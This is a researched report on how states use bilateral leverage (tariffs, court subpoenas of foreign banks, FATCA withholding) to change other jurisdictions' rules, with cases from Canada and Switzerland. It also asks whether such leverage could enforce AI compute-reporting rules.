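# How one state uses bilateral leverage to change another jurisdiction's regulation, and whether this could enforce AI disclosure and compute rules

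## What bilateral regulatory leverage is and how it works

Bilateral regulatory leverage is one state's use of something it controls, such as access to its market, its currency or its technology, to make another government change a rule. On 27 June 2025, President Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada and promised a new tariff because Canada meant to keep its digital services tax, a tax on what large technology firms earn from users in Canada (Fortune, 2025). Two days later, Canada said it would rescind the tax, and the two countries' leaders agreed to resume the talks (Department of Finance Canada, *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations*, 2025).

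Governments have used the same method against bank secrecy and many kinds of foreign tax rules. It matters for AI because a few states control the supply of advanced chips, and one of them might use that control to make other governments report or limit the computing power their developers use. Tax and banking are better cases for learning how the method works because it has a record there. Following research on economic sanctions, this report calls the state that applies the pressure the sender and the state whose rule it wants changed the target.

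### The working parts

Canada's case has five parts: a demand, something withheld, a party harmed by the withholding, a rule change, and a check that the change is real. The demand was simply that Canada drop one tax. Trump withheld negotiations and said a tariff would follow within a week.

Bilateral pressure can fall on private parties instead of the government that wrote the rule. A tariff falls on exporters and their customers, while other measures target a foreign firm directly. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) models a dominant country that has no legal authority over foreign firms, and so makes each one choose between meeting its demand and losing the inputs it controls. One of the paper's real cases is American pressure on the bank HSBC to reveal its transactions with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. If the firm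 complies, no foreign law has to change. But if the law of its home country forbids compliance, its own government has a reason to amend that law to protect the firm, even if the country applying the pressure never approached that government.

In June 2025 Canada only promised to repeal the tax. It remained law until 26 March 2026, when the Parliament of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) received royal assent. Anyone could then confirm the repeal by reading the statute. Compliance with a demand for a new reporting duty is much harder to check. A parliament can pass the duty in a week, but the sender still won't know whether the banks file complete reports. Paper compliance is the usual name for a rule that exists in law but goes unenforced or is easy to avoid.

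### Other ways a rule travels

Rules also spread between countries without anyone demanding it. In the introduction to a symposium on the spread of liberal policies, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish coercion from competition, learning and emulation. In competition, a government cuts a tax because a rival for the same investment has cut its own. In learning, it copies a policy that seems to have worked elsewhere. In emulation, it copies a policy because respectable countries have it, whether or not anyone can show that it works. Only coercion is leverage in the sense used here. Simmons and colleagues set a sensible test for coercion, which Canada's case easily meets: identify who is applying the pressure, show that they wanted the policy, and show how they influenced the outcome.

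Many cases are less clear. Countries that borrow from the International Monetary Fund are much more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties, which could reflect pressure from the Fund. But Simmons and colleagues also cite an argument that some governments accept the Fund's loans because they want an outsider to impose the conditions. An outside observer can't tell whether a finance minister gave in to a foreign threat or privately welcomed it.

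Imitation can also lead governments to adopt rules they don't carry out. Many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but ratification raised welfare spending only in the developed ones. So a lack of enforcement doesn't by itself show that a government was coerced into adopting a rule.

Firms sometimes voluntarily follow a large market's rules in other countries. A manufacturer may build every unit to the rules of its biggest market because one production line costs less than two. This pattern is often called the Brussels effect, after the European Union's product and privacy rules. The firm changes its behaviour everywhere, although the other governments have not changed their rules and nobody has threatened them.

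Standards agreed by many states are harder to distinguish from leverage. Simmons and colleagues discuss the Basel Accord, a set of rules on bank capital, as "soft" coercion, in which powerful countries settle on an approach and weaker ones are expected to join, whether or not anyone intends to coerce them. That is a rather loose use of "coercion". It seems more useful to count a common standard as leverage only where a particular state penalizes others for staying out, and to look for such a penalty before concluding that everyone signed willingly.

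### The European Union's legal definition

Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, defines the hostile form of leverage, which it calls economic coercion. This exists where a country outside the Union uses or threatens a trade or investment measure to make the Union or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, or to keep it from doing so, and thereby interferes in their "legitimate sovereign choices".

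The definition's terms are broad. A "measure" can be an omission as well as an action, so refusing to issue a licence could qualify. An "act" need not be a law, since even a public body expressing a position counts. If a member state had been in Canada's position, a tariff threatened to make it remove its tax would fit the wording on its face.

Besides checking whether a measure fits the wording, the Commission and the Council must weigh how severe and lasting it is, whether the country has a pattern of such interference, and how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty. They must also consider whether the country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the dispute. The preamble states that a threat must be credible to fall under the regulation, and gives international peace and security, human rights, the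 environment and climate change as examples of legitimate concerns. The list is open, but it does not mention tax evasion or AI safety. A state that threatened the Union to obtain reports on computing power would presumably cite international security, and would have a stronger case if it had negotiated first.

The regulation exists to defend the Union, so its definition of coercion leaves out several kinds of leverage. The largest is inducement. A state that offers money or market access in return for a new rule has not coerced anyone under Article 2. Scholars often define coercion differently. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) describes theorists of coercion as concerned with powerful states that promise aid as well as those that threaten sanctions. The regulation also does not cover the Union's own pressure on others. It applies to pressure over acts of public authorities,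 so pressure that seeks only to change what a European bank does seems to fall outside it.

The political scientist David Baldwin defines economic sanctions broadly, as any use of economic tools to influence any part of another international actor's behaviour, including its beliefs and attitudes (Aakre 2006, *When Do (Explicit) Threats Of Sanctions Work?*). Bilateral regulatory leverage is narrower because it always targets a rule, though it includes offers as well as threats and so covers more means than the European definition.

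### When a target gives way

Whether leverage works comes down to two comparisons, one made by each side. Let $c$ be what changing the rule would cost the target, $L$ the loss it would suffer if the sender carried out the threat, $p$ the probability that the sender will do so, and $b$ any benefit on offer. The target yields if

$$c < pL + b.$$

For the sender, let $k$ be the cost of carrying out the threat, $g$ the direct gain from doing so, and $r$ the gain in reputation, meaning the value of being believed next time. The threat is credible if

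$$k < g + r.$$

An invented example shows how the two work. Northland, a large country, wants Isla, a small one, to make its banks report the accounts of Northland's citizens. Reporting would cost Isla $300 million in lost business. Northland threatens a tax on payments to Isla's banks that would cost Isla $800 million. If Isla thinks there is a 50% chance that Northland will impose the tax, its expected loss from refusing is $400 million, so it yields. If it thinks the chance is only 30%, the expected loss falls to $240 million and it refuses, though it would yield if Northland combined the threat with an offer of $80 million. Imposing the tax would cost Northland $100 million and directly gain it $70 million, so Northland is bluffing unless it has another reason to act, such as a reputation with other banking centres that it values at $50 million.

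The comparisons are connected because $p$ is the target's estimate of the probability that the sender's inequality holds. Isla can probably estimate what the tax would cost Northland, but it knows much less about how much Northland values its reputation. A value of $p$ such as one half reflects that uncertainty.

In the model in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz 2005), a sender prefers heavy sanctions to doing nothing if keeping them up until the target yields costs less than the harm from the target's conduct plus an "audience cost", the political harm that domestic interest groups inflict on a government that fails to act. Part of $g$ can therefore be purely domestic, and a threat that looks ruinous for the sender's economy may still be credible if backing down would be worse at home. This game and the related one that Aakre builds from it are each played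 only once, and Aakre acknowledges that a one-shot game leaves out reputation. The omission matters for regulatory pressure because a sender often has several similar targets, and the others are watching what happens to the first.

Hovi and colleagues also insist on a condition that the simple inequalities hide. A threat must be contingent, which means that yielding has to make it go away. Suppose the target sees a probability $q$ that the sender will impose the penalty even after it has yielded. Refusing then costs $pL$ and yielding costs $c + qL - b$, so the target yields only if

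$$c < (p - q)L + b.$$

With $p$ at one half and $q$ at 0.2, Isla is again comparing $240 million with $300 million, so it refuses. Northland is as dangerous as before, but it might now harm Isla even if Isla complies.

Hovi and colleagues use Libya as an example. Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992. Libya held out, by one account because its leaders believed Washington would block the lifting of sanctions whatever they did. A later Security Council resolution explicitly stated that the UN would suspend the sanctions once Libya handed over the suspects, and Libya then handed them over for trial in the Netherlands. Hovi and colleagues rightly treat the case as an illustration rather than proof, since other things also changed over those years.

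In the model of Clayton and colleagues, the loss $L$ to a firm cut off by the dominant country depends on how much the firm spends on the input and how easily it can replace that input. They estimate that American power rests heavily on financial services and Chinese power much more on manufacturing trade, although the American figure depends on an uncertain assumption about how replaceable those services are. The model also allows for evasion, for instance by routing goods through a third country. If evasion succeeds half the time, the expected loss halves. Targets can also reduce $L$ in advance. After American sanctions in 2014, Russia built its own system for messages between banks, a poor but usable substitute for the global one.

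Eaton and Engers (1992), in *Sanctions*, find that what a sender can extract depends on how patient each side is and how much each suffers, and that a sanction that harms the target less can sometimes achieve more. The inequalities suggest one way this could happen. A milder measure usually harms the sender less too, so the target takes the threat more seriously, and $p$ can rise by more than $L$ falls.

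A sender with more leverage may also demand more. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the dominant country makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and raises its demands until the target is no better off accepting than refusing. Greater leverage then produces a larger concession, which a count of successes and failures would not show.

The analysis so far has not allowed for cheating. If the sender cannot see whether the target enforces the new rule, the target can also adopt the rule and not enforce it, which may cost very little. Suppose Isla could pass a reporting law and ignore it for $30 million. An expected loss of $240 million would not be enough to make Isla actually report, but it would be enough to make it pass the law. A sender that cannot check compliance can therefore get the exact text it asked for even when its threat is too weak to change the target's conduct.

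### The tax and banking terms

Bank secrecy laws forbid banks to disclose who their clients are or what those clients hold. Strict versions forbid disclosure even to the tax authority of a client's own country. Tax treaties divide the right to tax cross-border income between two states, and usually lower the withholding taxes that each state charges on payments to the other's residents. The payer deducts a withholding tax before sending the money to a foreign recipient. This makes the tax a convenient threat, because the banks and companies of the state making the threat can collect it without the target's cooperation.

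The sender in these disputes usually wants information, which states can supply in two ways. Under exchange on request, a tax authority asks its foreign counterpart about a particular taxpayer, so it must already have somebody in mind. Under automatic exchange, the authorities regularly send each other account data in bulk, including data on people whom nobody suspected.

For decades, offshore centres resisted even requests for assistance. Yet Hakelberg (2016), in *Power in International Tax Policy*, notes that since 2014 more than 100 countries, including every major offshore centre, have agreed to automatic exchange. Paying these centres to cooperate was never a promising alternative. Hakelberg (2016), in *Coercion in international tax cooperation*, points out that voters elsewhere would hardly agree to compensate a tax haven for its lost profits, and that the money would probably not support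 local wages and jobs as the banking business had. In the terms above, $c$ is large and $b$ is close to zero, so cooperation depends almost entirely on the threat. Hakelberg concludes that coercion by a great power seems to be a prerequisite for cooperation in tax matters, and that the size of a state's internal market determines whether it is a great power for this purpose.

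## Prosecuting foreign banks until their government changes the law

American prosecutors pressured offshore banks decades before any tax haven agreed to automatic exchange. They used ordinary court orders against one bank at a time, and for years they sought only the records of particular suspects. The method eventually forced Switzerland to give up much of its bank secrecy, but only after prosecutors used it on a very large bank.

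This method depends on a bank doing business in two countries. Suppose a bank has one branch in Miami and another in Nassau, where disclosing a client's account is a crime. A grand jury, the panel that investigates serious federal crimes in the United States, issues a subpoena, an order to produce evidence, for the Nassau records. Prosecutors serve it on the Miami branch. *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* explains that a grand jury can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, and that the government has to go to court only if the bank resists.

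If the bank resists, a judge can order it to comply, hold it in contempt and fine it for every day it refuses. To avoid breaking one country's law or the other, the bank can ask the client to waive secrecy, ask a court or minister at home for permission to disclose, or give up its American business. If none of these is possible, it can only hope that its own government will change the rule.

The bank pays the fine, and the government that would have to change the rule loses nothing directly. The fine therefore puts pressure on that government only to the extent that it cares what happens to the bank.

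### Daily fines on the Bank of Nova Scotia

Lawyers still call these orders Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas, after a Canadian bank with branches in more than 40 countries. In September 1981, American prosecutors investigating tax and drug offences served one on the bank's Miami agency, demanding a customer's records in the Bahamas. Under Bahamian law, anyone who disclosed such records faced a fine of up to $15,000 and two years in prison. The bank argued that the prosecutors should ask a Bahamian court for the records instead.

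The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida, rejected this argument in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1982). It reasoned that asking a Bahamian court would take time and money, and that the Bahamian court apparently had no power to order disclosure if the only crime was an American tax offence. The judges also pointed out that the secrecy law had many exceptions and that the Bahamian government had done nothing to stop the bank from complying.

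Prosecutors served another subpoena in March 1983 that also covered the Cayman Islands. A Cayman court forbade the bank to hand over anything. By October the bank had produced one photocopied document, and the trial judge set a fine of $25,000 a day. On 11 November the Bahamian attorney general issued an order that let the bank produce its Bahamian records, and the fine began to run on 14 November. The Cayman court refused permission again, but on 17 November the islands' governor used a power in the secrecy law to authorise disclosure.

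Secrecy law had little to do with most of the $1,825,000 fine. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (1984), only $100,000, or four days' worth, accrued while the Cayman records were also missing. The rest accrued while the bank was still finding Bahamian records, many of them in an unlabelled box, that it was already free to disclose.

Two governments had thus given way within a week without changing a statute. The fine's influence on them is hard to judge, because Cayman officials had already been looking for a compromise. They had met American officials in Miami in September 1982 and then proposed a procedure for requests, which excluded tax offences. The Justice Department was willing to try it but expressly kept the option of going to American courts. When Britain and the Cayman Islands later argued that the procedure bound the United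 States, the appeal judges disagreed. In 1984 Britain and the United States made a formal agreement on obtaining Cayman evidence in drug cases. The islands had good reason to want one, since American judges had shown that they would proceed without it.

### Banca della Svizzera Italiana and insider trading

On 10 March 1981 Banca della Svizzera Italiana (BSI), a Swiss bank, bought 3,000 shares of the American mining company St. Joe Minerals and options on about 105,500 more. The next day a subsidiary of the drinks company Seagram offered $45 a share for the stock, which had been trading at about $30. The trades made almost $2 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, persuaded a court to freeze the proceeds in New York and demanded the names of the clients BSI had traded for. BSI refused for eight months, citing Swiss secrecy law.

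At a hearing on 6 November 1981, Judge Milton Pollack announced that he would order disclosure and impose severe contempt sanctions if the bank refused. BSI then obtained a waiver of secrecy and began to answer the SEC's questions. Pollack's opinion in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Banca Della Svizzera Italiana* (Southern District of New York, 1981) contains only the threat of sanctions, although the SEC Historical Society writes that he fined the bank $50,000 a day.

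Swiss law did not have to change for BSI to comply, because the secret belonged to the client, who could waive it. But a waiver solves the problem only for that client. Pollack also noted that the Swiss government knew about the case and had not objected. In 1982 the two governments signed a memorandum on evidence in insider-trading cases, and in 1988 Switzerland made insider trading a crime. Pollack's order probably helped to bring this about, since it alarmed Swiss bankers, but other causes could easily have contributed, because the new offence came almost seven years after the order.

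American regulators could also deny access to a market directly. Pollack cites an October 1981 decision in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission barred another Swiss bank from American futures markets for 90 days because it had withheld information. That bank, too, said Swiss law required it to withhold the information.

### UBS and the Swiss state

Helping someone evade tax was a crime under American law but not under Swiss law. According to *Regulatory Territory and General Deterrence Across Borders*, American authorities did not enforce their law against foreign banks until 2008, when they pursued UBS, the largest bank in Switzerland.

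In 2000 UBS agreed to report the income of American clients who held American securities. Prosecutors alleged that its staff evaded the agreement by moving clients' assets into accounts in the names of sham entities, and that Swiss bankers made about 3,800 trips to the United States in 2004 alone to discuss clients' accounts. In February 2009 UBS accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but recommend its dismissal if the bank keeps its promises. Under the terms in the Justice Department's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2009), UBS agreed to pay $780 million and to stop serving Americans with undeclared accounts. It also immediately handed over some clients' names, as FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had ordered. According to Crook's *Swiss Bank settles U.S. tax charges*, about $380 million of the payment was surrendered profit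 and the rest covered tax that the United States had lost.

*Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters* (Emmenegger, 2017) explains why this worked on a government that had resisted for so long. Swiss banks depend on access to the American financial market, and Switzerland depends on the economic health of its largest banks, so a threat to indict UBS during a financial crisis was also a threat to the country. This explanation is persuasive, but it relies on Switzerland's unusual dependence on its largest banks. A state whose banks were smaller, or mattered less to its economy, could have let one of them fail.

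The Justice Department wanted far more names than it received in February. It sued almost immediately to enforce a "John Doe" summons, a demand for records of taxpayers whom the tax authority cannot yet name. *United States Asks Court to Enforce Summons for UBS Swiss Bank Account* (2009) puts the number of customers at up to 52,000. Individual waivers could hardly cover that many.

On 13 March 2009, while the suit was pending, Switzerland promised to adopt the OECD's standard for assisting foreign tax authorities in its tax treaties generally. It had previously assisted them only in cases of "tax fraud or the like", which excluded people who had simply failed to declare an account. The UBS case was only part of the reason for the change, because the OECD had been pressing for more transparency for years.

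The two governments settled on 19 August 2009. The United States would request information on about 4,450 accounts under the existing tax treaty, and Switzerland would process the request within a year. The United States stopped trying to enforce the summons but kept the right to resume if the results were disappointing. Switzerland also agreed to process requests about other banks if the facts resembled those at UBS. The Justice Department's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS* (2009) claims that the deal would cover "substantially all of the accounts of interest", which is generous given that the list was less than a tenth as long as the original demand.

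But the settlement put pressure on a wider group of clients. UBS was to notify the clients concerned over several months, so those who had received no notice could not tell whether one was on its way. Meanwhile, an American disclosure programme was open until 23 September. Clients who came forward by then would owe back taxes, interest and penalties that included 20% of the account's highest value. Those who waited and were caught risked a penalty of up to 50% of the account's value for each year.

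### The Swiss court and parliament

The Swiss government lacked the legal power to deliver all it had promised. On 21 January 2010 a UBS client won a test case in the Swiss Federal Administrative Court (*Legal Assistance Proceedings in the Case of UBS*, 2010). The judges ruled that failing to declare income, or to file the American form that identifies a taxpayer, was not "tax fraud or the like". According to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Federal Council Aims to Execute UBS Agreement with USA*, the court held that the settlement was only an agreement about applying the tax treaty, so it could not change the treaty's terms.

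The same court found that FINMA had broken the law when it ordered the February 2009 handover of more than 250 clients' data, as JURIST's *Switzerland court approves transfer of UBS client data to US* (2010) reports. Switzerland's highest court overruled that finding in 2011, long after the US had received the data.

To rescue the settlement, the government revised it and asked parliament to approve it. In early June 2010 the lower house rejected it by 104 votes to 76. According to JURIST's *Switzerland parliament votes to send US banking treaty to referendum* (2010), the Justice Department had warned that it would resume its suit for all 52,000 names if parliament failed to act before the session ended. The nationalist Swiss People's Party then dropped its opposition, the Associated Press (2010) reported, and on 15 June the lower house approved the deal by 81 votes to 61, with 53 abstentions.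 Two days later parliament decided not to allow a referendum, which could not have taken place before 2011. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Parliament approves UBS Agreement* (2010) gives the votes.

The American deadline seems to have changed the vote, although the counts don't show why members voted as they did. The 53 abstentions suggest that many members wanted neither to vote for the deal nor to be responsible for its failure.

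In July 2010 the Federal Administrative Court rejected another client's attempt to keep her data secret. Because parliament had since approved the agreement, the judges considered themselves bound by it even if it violated the Swiss constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights, Tax Notes' *Swiss Court Upholds Release of UBS Client Data to U.S. Tax Authorities* reports. Swiss officials finished examining the 4,450 files on time. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) withdrew its summons on 15 November 2010, according to the chronology in the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland*.

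### Sovereignty and retroactive law

Switzerland had objected to the summons in a brief to the Miami court in April 2009. It argued that only Swiss authorities may compel anyone to produce evidence on Swiss territory (Government of Switzerland, 2009). Gathering evidence there for a foreign government without permission has been a crime since 1937, and UBS would also have violated two secrecy laws by complying. Switzerland also objected that the United States had signed a tax treaty that limited how it could obtain information and was now going around that limit, when it could have withdrawn from the treaty instead.

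The IRS replied that the treaty was not the only lawful way to obtain information and that Swiss secrecy had exceptions. It also argued that the court should weigh Swiss interests against the conduct of UBS, which for at least seven years had "actively helped tens of thousands of Americans break U.S. laws". It argued that a Swiss court would probably excuse a bank that the United States had compelled to act.

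In July the Swiss government responded by citing a recent conviction in Basel, where a court had punished a man for giving client information to German authorities, even though he did it to avoid a longer prison term. Compulsion was evidently a weak excuse. The government also answered the point about exceptions well, noting that American police can search a house with a warrant, but nobody concludes that the constitutional protection against searches is unimportant.

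The July filing also contained a threat that Switzerland would, if necessary, take control of the data at UBS and forbid the bank to comply. Switzerland had done something similar in the 1980s, when it confiscated documents that an American court had ordered the commodities company Marc Rich & Co. to produce. The appeals court sent that case back to determine whether Switzerland actually held the papers, because a court can use civil contempt only against someone who can obey. Seizing the UBS data might therefore have defeated the summons, but the governments settled before any judge had to decide. A seizure would not have protected UBS from an indictment.

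The best argument on the American side comes from a 1984 Eleventh Circuit decision that predates the UBS case. The court reasoned that the Bank of Nova Scotia had chosen to operate in many countries and had accepted the risk that those countries' orders would sometimes conflict. That reasoning seems fair when applied to a bank, but it is less convincing when applied to the Swiss government, which had made no such choice, or to account holders against whom, as the Swiss pointed out, the IRS had made no specific allegations.

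The 2010 agreement also had a retroactive effect. A client who had merely failed to declare an account was safe from disclosure under the January ruling but had lost that protection by July, although the conduct was the same. In the American view, these clients already owed the tax and had a duty to report their foreign accounts, so only the chance of discovery had changed. Bankers had a somewhat better complaint, because the American offence existed when they acted but nobody had enforced it against foreign banks, and their conduct was not a crime at home.

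### Wegelin, Credit Suisse and the 2013 programme

Prosecutors turned next to Wegelin & Co., Switzerland's oldest bank. Wegelin had no American branch, but it had a correspondent account in the United States, meaning an account at another bank through which it could make payments in dollars. American authorities could therefore threaten its access to dollars, which Swiss banks need to pay one another. They indicted Wegelin in 2012, and the bank collapsed that year.

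Fourteen more banks had unsettled cases by August 2013, including Credit Suisse, Julius Bär and Pictet. *The U.S. Tax Program for Swiss banks* describes the whole industry as appearing to be "under siege" at the time. That month, the Justice Department and the Swiss finance department issued a joint statement that created a programme for Swiss banks not yet under investigation. A bank could avoid prosecution if it disclosed its American business, paid a penalty and reported where departing clients had sent their money. Those reports gave prosecutors leads on other banks.

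The penalty was 20% of the highest total value of the undeclared American accounts that a bank held on 1 August 2008, 30% for accounts opened in the following seven months, and 50% for those opened after February 2009. This scale partly addresses the complaint about retroactive enforcement, because the rate was highest for accounts that a bank accepted after the UBS settlement had made the danger obvious. Eighty banks settled on these terms between March 2015 and January 2016 and paid more than $1.36 billion in total.

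Credit Suisse could not join because it was already under investigation. It pleaded guilty in May 2014 and agreed to pay $2.6 billion, more than three times what UBS had paid.

In 2009 the Swiss government was threatening to seize a bank's data to keep it from the Americans, but by 2013 it was helping to design the process by which its banks confessed. FATCA, which Congress passed in 2010, would use the same dependence on American payments to put pressure on banks everywhere without prosecuting each one.

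### Banks that are hard to reach

Emmenegger thinks two kinds of bank are less safe from American law enforcement than they seem: those based mainly abroad, and those so large that their collapse would cause a wider crisis.

Wegelin's collapse shows that a foreign bank can be vulnerable to US prosecution even without an American branch. Emmenegger's *The long arm of justice* (2015) argues that internationally active banks can no longer survive without access to the dollar system. If so, only banks that can do without dollars are out of reach, which excludes most banks that would attract wealthy foreign clients.

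However, a bank can refuse to comply even when American courts have jurisdiction over it. In an investigation that reached the courts in 2018, prosecutors sought records from three Chinese banks. Two had American branches and received Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas. The third had only a correspondent account in the United States, so prosecutors subpoenaed it under the PATRIOT Act of 2001, which covers foreign banks with such accounts. Chinese law forbade disclosure without a request under the legal-assistance treaty between the two countries, but the Justice Department had not made one because China had rarely cooperated. In March 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the banks to produce the records, and according to the court, none did. Freshfields' *Banks face difficult decisions on compliance with US subpoenas for records* (2019) reports that the judge fined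 each bank $50,000 a day but suspended the penalty while they appealed.

Even in full, that fine would come to about $18 million a year, which a large bank can easily afford. A bank in that position probably has more to fear from its own government than from an American judge. Prosecutors would need a far heavier threat to change its behavior, such as cutting off its access to dollars. China could then retaliate against American firms in ways that Switzerland could not.

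Prosecuting a large bank poses a different difficulty, because its collapse could also harm the state prosecuting it. Prosecutors could ruin Wegelin with little harm to anyone outside Switzerland, but if UBS had failed in early 2009, the damage would have spread through a financial system already in crisis. Switzerland still gave way, presumably because it could not accept even a small chance of losing UBS.

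Emmenegger argues that American authorities first used their power on smaller banks and later learned to manage market expectations well enough to pursue the largest. Credit Suisse's guilty plea fits this account. But to calm the markets, the authorities must convince investors that the bank will survive, and the bank hears those assurances too. That leaves the threat of a very large fine, which worries the bank's shareholders much more than it worries its home government.

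## Making access to US payments depend on reporting: FATCA and its spread

Prosecutors took years to weaken Swiss bank secrecy because they had to build a case against each bank. In March 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which applies without any evidence that a bank did something wrong. It makes American payers withhold 30% of certain payments to any foreign financial institution that has not agreed to report its American clients. By the time withholding began on 1 July 2014, about 100 jurisdictions had at least settled the terms of an agreement that would let their banks comply.

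### From registration to withholding

The law covers banks, investment funds and some insurers. The IRS's *FATCA information for foreign financial institutions and entities* lists exempt entities, including most government bodies and certain small local institutions.

Everyone else registers on an IRS website. According to an IRS manual (2025), staff check that each applicant exists and is not under American sanctions, then issue it an identification number. The IRS publishes a list of the institutions that hold a number on the first day of every month. An American payer can look up a foreign bank before sending it money, and need not withhold if the bank is on the list. The list doesn't show whether a bank's reports are complete.

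A registered bank then has to find its American clients, including any who never told it they were American. The US Treasury's template, *Model 1 IGA Annex I* (2014), lets a bank ignore existing individual accounts holding $50,000 or less at the end of June 2014. For accounts between that amount and $1 million, the bank searches its electronic records for signs of an American connection. A companion template, *Model 2 IGA Annex I* (2013), lists signs such as an American birthplace, a current American address or telephone number, and standing instructions to send money to an account in the United States.

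Birthplace matters because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. Someone born in Boston who left as an infant is probably an American taxpayer, even if they don't know it. People in this position often call themselves accidental Americans.

Under the statute, as printed in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, the bank must report each year, for each American account, the holder's name, address and taxpayer number, the account number, and the balance. Unless the Treasury decides otherwise, the bank must also report the total paid in and taken out. If a foreign company with substantial American owners holds the account, the bank must name those owners. The 2010 act also makes American taxpayers declare large foreign holdings themselves, so the IRS can compare the bank's report with the client's.

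The bank must withhold 30% of any US-source payment it passes on to a client who refuses to provide the required information. If local secrecy law forbids the report, the bank must ask the client to waive the law's protection, and must close the account if the client refuses.

The tax falls on US-source income such as interest, dividends and rents. Foreign governments and central banks are exempt, so the tax gives countries that keep their reserves in US government debt no reason to sell it.

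### Why a bank with few American clients complies

Suppose a bank in Isla, the invented banking centre, has 30 American clients who together pay it $300,000 a year in fees. It also holds $1 billion of American bonds for clients from other countries, which pay 4%, or $40 million a year. If the bank did not register, American payers would withhold $12 million of that interest, 40 times the fees from its American clients. Its other clients would soon move their bonds to a bank that had registered.

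The bank's loss from refusing therefore depends on its American investments, while its cost of complying depends on how many American clients it has and how expensive they are to find. An international bank can have large American investments and hardly any American clients.

The tax also applies to the whole payment, not just the bank's profit on it. If the bank in Isla had borrowed at 3.5% to buy those bonds for itself, it would earn a margin of 0.5% and pay a tax of 1.2%. It could not avoid the tax by moving its American clients to a subsidiary, because the statute generally applies to every financial institution under the same majority ownership.

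Other foreign banks add to the pressure. Under the statute, a bank with an IRS agreement must withhold 30% when it passes an American-source payment to a bank that does not comply. It would have to work out which part of each transfer came from the United States, and it could owe the tax if it made a mistake, so refusing to deal with the other bank is simpler. A bank that owns no American investments may therefore still need to register to keep its accounts at banks that do.

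FATCA also avoids two common weaknesses of threats. Congress wrote the penalty into law, so no official has to decide whether to use it against a particular country, and a target has little reason to think the United States is bluffing. A bank that complies stops owing the tax. In the earlier inequalities, $p$ is therefore close to one and $q$ is close to zero.

The threat could still have harmed the United States if foreign investors had sold their American assets instead of reporting. Hakelberg (2014), in *The Power Politics of International Tax Cooperation*, thought this unlikely because no other market was nearly as large. Between 2008 and 2012, American shares made up 55% to 60% of the combined value of the world's five largest stock markets. This measure is rough because it leaves out American debt, which foreign banks also hold in large amounts, but probably no other country's markets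 could have absorbed the money.

### Secrecy laws and the two model agreements

Client waivers could not resolve every conflict with local law, because they did not lift bans like Switzerland's on gathering evidence for foreign governments. A bank subject to such a ban had to break it or pay the American tax, unless its government changed the law.

In July 2012 the US Treasury published a model intergovernmental agreement, drawn up in consultation with France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, The Tax Adviser reported. The Treasury later added a second model. An IRS notice published by Tax Notes describes both models as a response to cases where foreign law would prevent a bank from complying.

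The IRS's *FATCA information for governments* describes how each model works. Under Model 1, banks report their American accounts to their own country's tax authority, which sends the data to the IRS. The bank is then obeying domestic law, so handing over the data no longer breaches secrecy. Under Model 2, banks report directly to the IRS, and their government promises to direct and enable them to do so. If the holder of an existing account does not consent, the bank reports the account only as part of a total. The IRS can then use that total to ask the other government for details of all the accounts in it.

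Both models turn a demand on banks into a change in another country's law. Model 1 goes further, because the foreign tax authority also takes over collecting the reports. In return, the agreements reduce paperwork for that country's banks and remove their main legal difficulty.

Governments were slow to sign FATCA agreements. In November 2012 the Treasury announced that it was negotiating with more than 50 jurisdictions, but International Tax Review's *US signs FATCA intergovernmental agreements with Chile and Finland* (2014) described progress as still slow 16 months later. In April 2014, less than three months before withholding was due to begin, the United States announced that it would treat a jurisdiction as having an agreement once the two sides had agreed on the substance, even if they had not signed. The number of jurisdictions treated as having agreements soon passed 50, according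 to International Tax Review's *US updates FATCA list of intergovernmental agreements*.

The US Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* now lists 113 jurisdictions. About 100 of them have the same effective date, 30 June 2014, the day before withholding began. The shared date exaggerates the last-minute rush, because the Treasury gives it even to countries such as Mexico whose agreements were already in force. Still, the deadline evidently pushed governments to reach agreements.

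Seven jurisdictions on the list, including China and Indonesia, have reached an agreement in substance but still not signed it. The United States has treated China as having a Model 1 agreement since June 2014, so Chinese banks have been protected for more than 12 years by an agreement that China has not formally accepted. The Treasury may have preferred this to imposing a 30% tax on some of the largest banks in the world.

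### Switzerland's slow move to Model 1

Switzerland chose Model 2, and its agreement came into force on 2 June 2014. Swiss banks report clients who consent, and the United States has to ask the Swiss authorities about the rest through group requests. *FATCA agreement* (2026), a page by the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance (SIF), notes that the United States has been able to make these requests only since 20 September 2019, when a change to the tax treaty took effect. The requests can go back to June 2014. Refusing consent in 2014 therefore delayed disclosure by at least five years but did not rule it out.

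Under Model 2, Switzerland also received no data it could use against its own tax evaders. The Swiss government's *Switzerland and United States agree on mutual exchange of financial account data* (2024) describes the existing flow of data as unilateral. In October 2014, the government decided to seek a Model 1 agreement, and the two countries signed one on 27 June 2024. Under the new agreement, Swiss banks will report to the Swiss tax authority, and Switzerland will automatically receive some American data in return.

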